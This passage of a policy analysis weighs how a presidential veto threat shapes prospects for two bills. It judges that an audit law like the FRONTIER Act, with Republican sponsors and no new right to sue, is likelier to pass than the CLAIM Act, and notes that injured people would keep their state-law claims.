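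President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce lighter regulation. An audit law like the FRONTIER Act, which has Republican sponsors and adds no new right to sue, seems more likely to survive than the CLAIM Act. If Congress passed only the audit law, injured people would keep their claims under state law, and courts would still decide how much weight to give a passed assessment.
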